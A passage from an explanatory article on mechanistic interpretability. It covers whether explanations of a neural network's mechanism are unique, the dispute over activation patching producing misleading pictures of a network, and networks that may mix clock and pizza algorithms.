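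Méloux and colleagues don't insist on a unique explanation, since prediction and control may be enough for some purposes, as long as researchers state those purposes. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. But they think current tests are too weak for people who want to understand the mechanism itself. Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't help much, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, justify leaving any component out, and pass several kinds of test.

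The same disagreement arose when Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of how a network works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still predict and control the network's behaviour. Both points can be true. The supposed carry in Llama is useful for changing the tens digit, but it would probably be a poor guide to which sums the model gets wrong, because the model hardly needs it to add.

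A false mechanism can predict one set of interventions perfectly and fail on the next, so the pragmatic view is harder to satisfy than it first seems. In the subtracting network, the false account works until b passes 10. Someone who only needs smaller numbers can safely rely on that account, but someone who plans to use the network on larger numbers, or to train it further, has a practical reason to find out that the network subtracts first. Looking for a single mechanism can also be a mistake. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks may use the clock algorithm on some of their circles and the pizza algorithm on others, in which case neither name alone would be correct.
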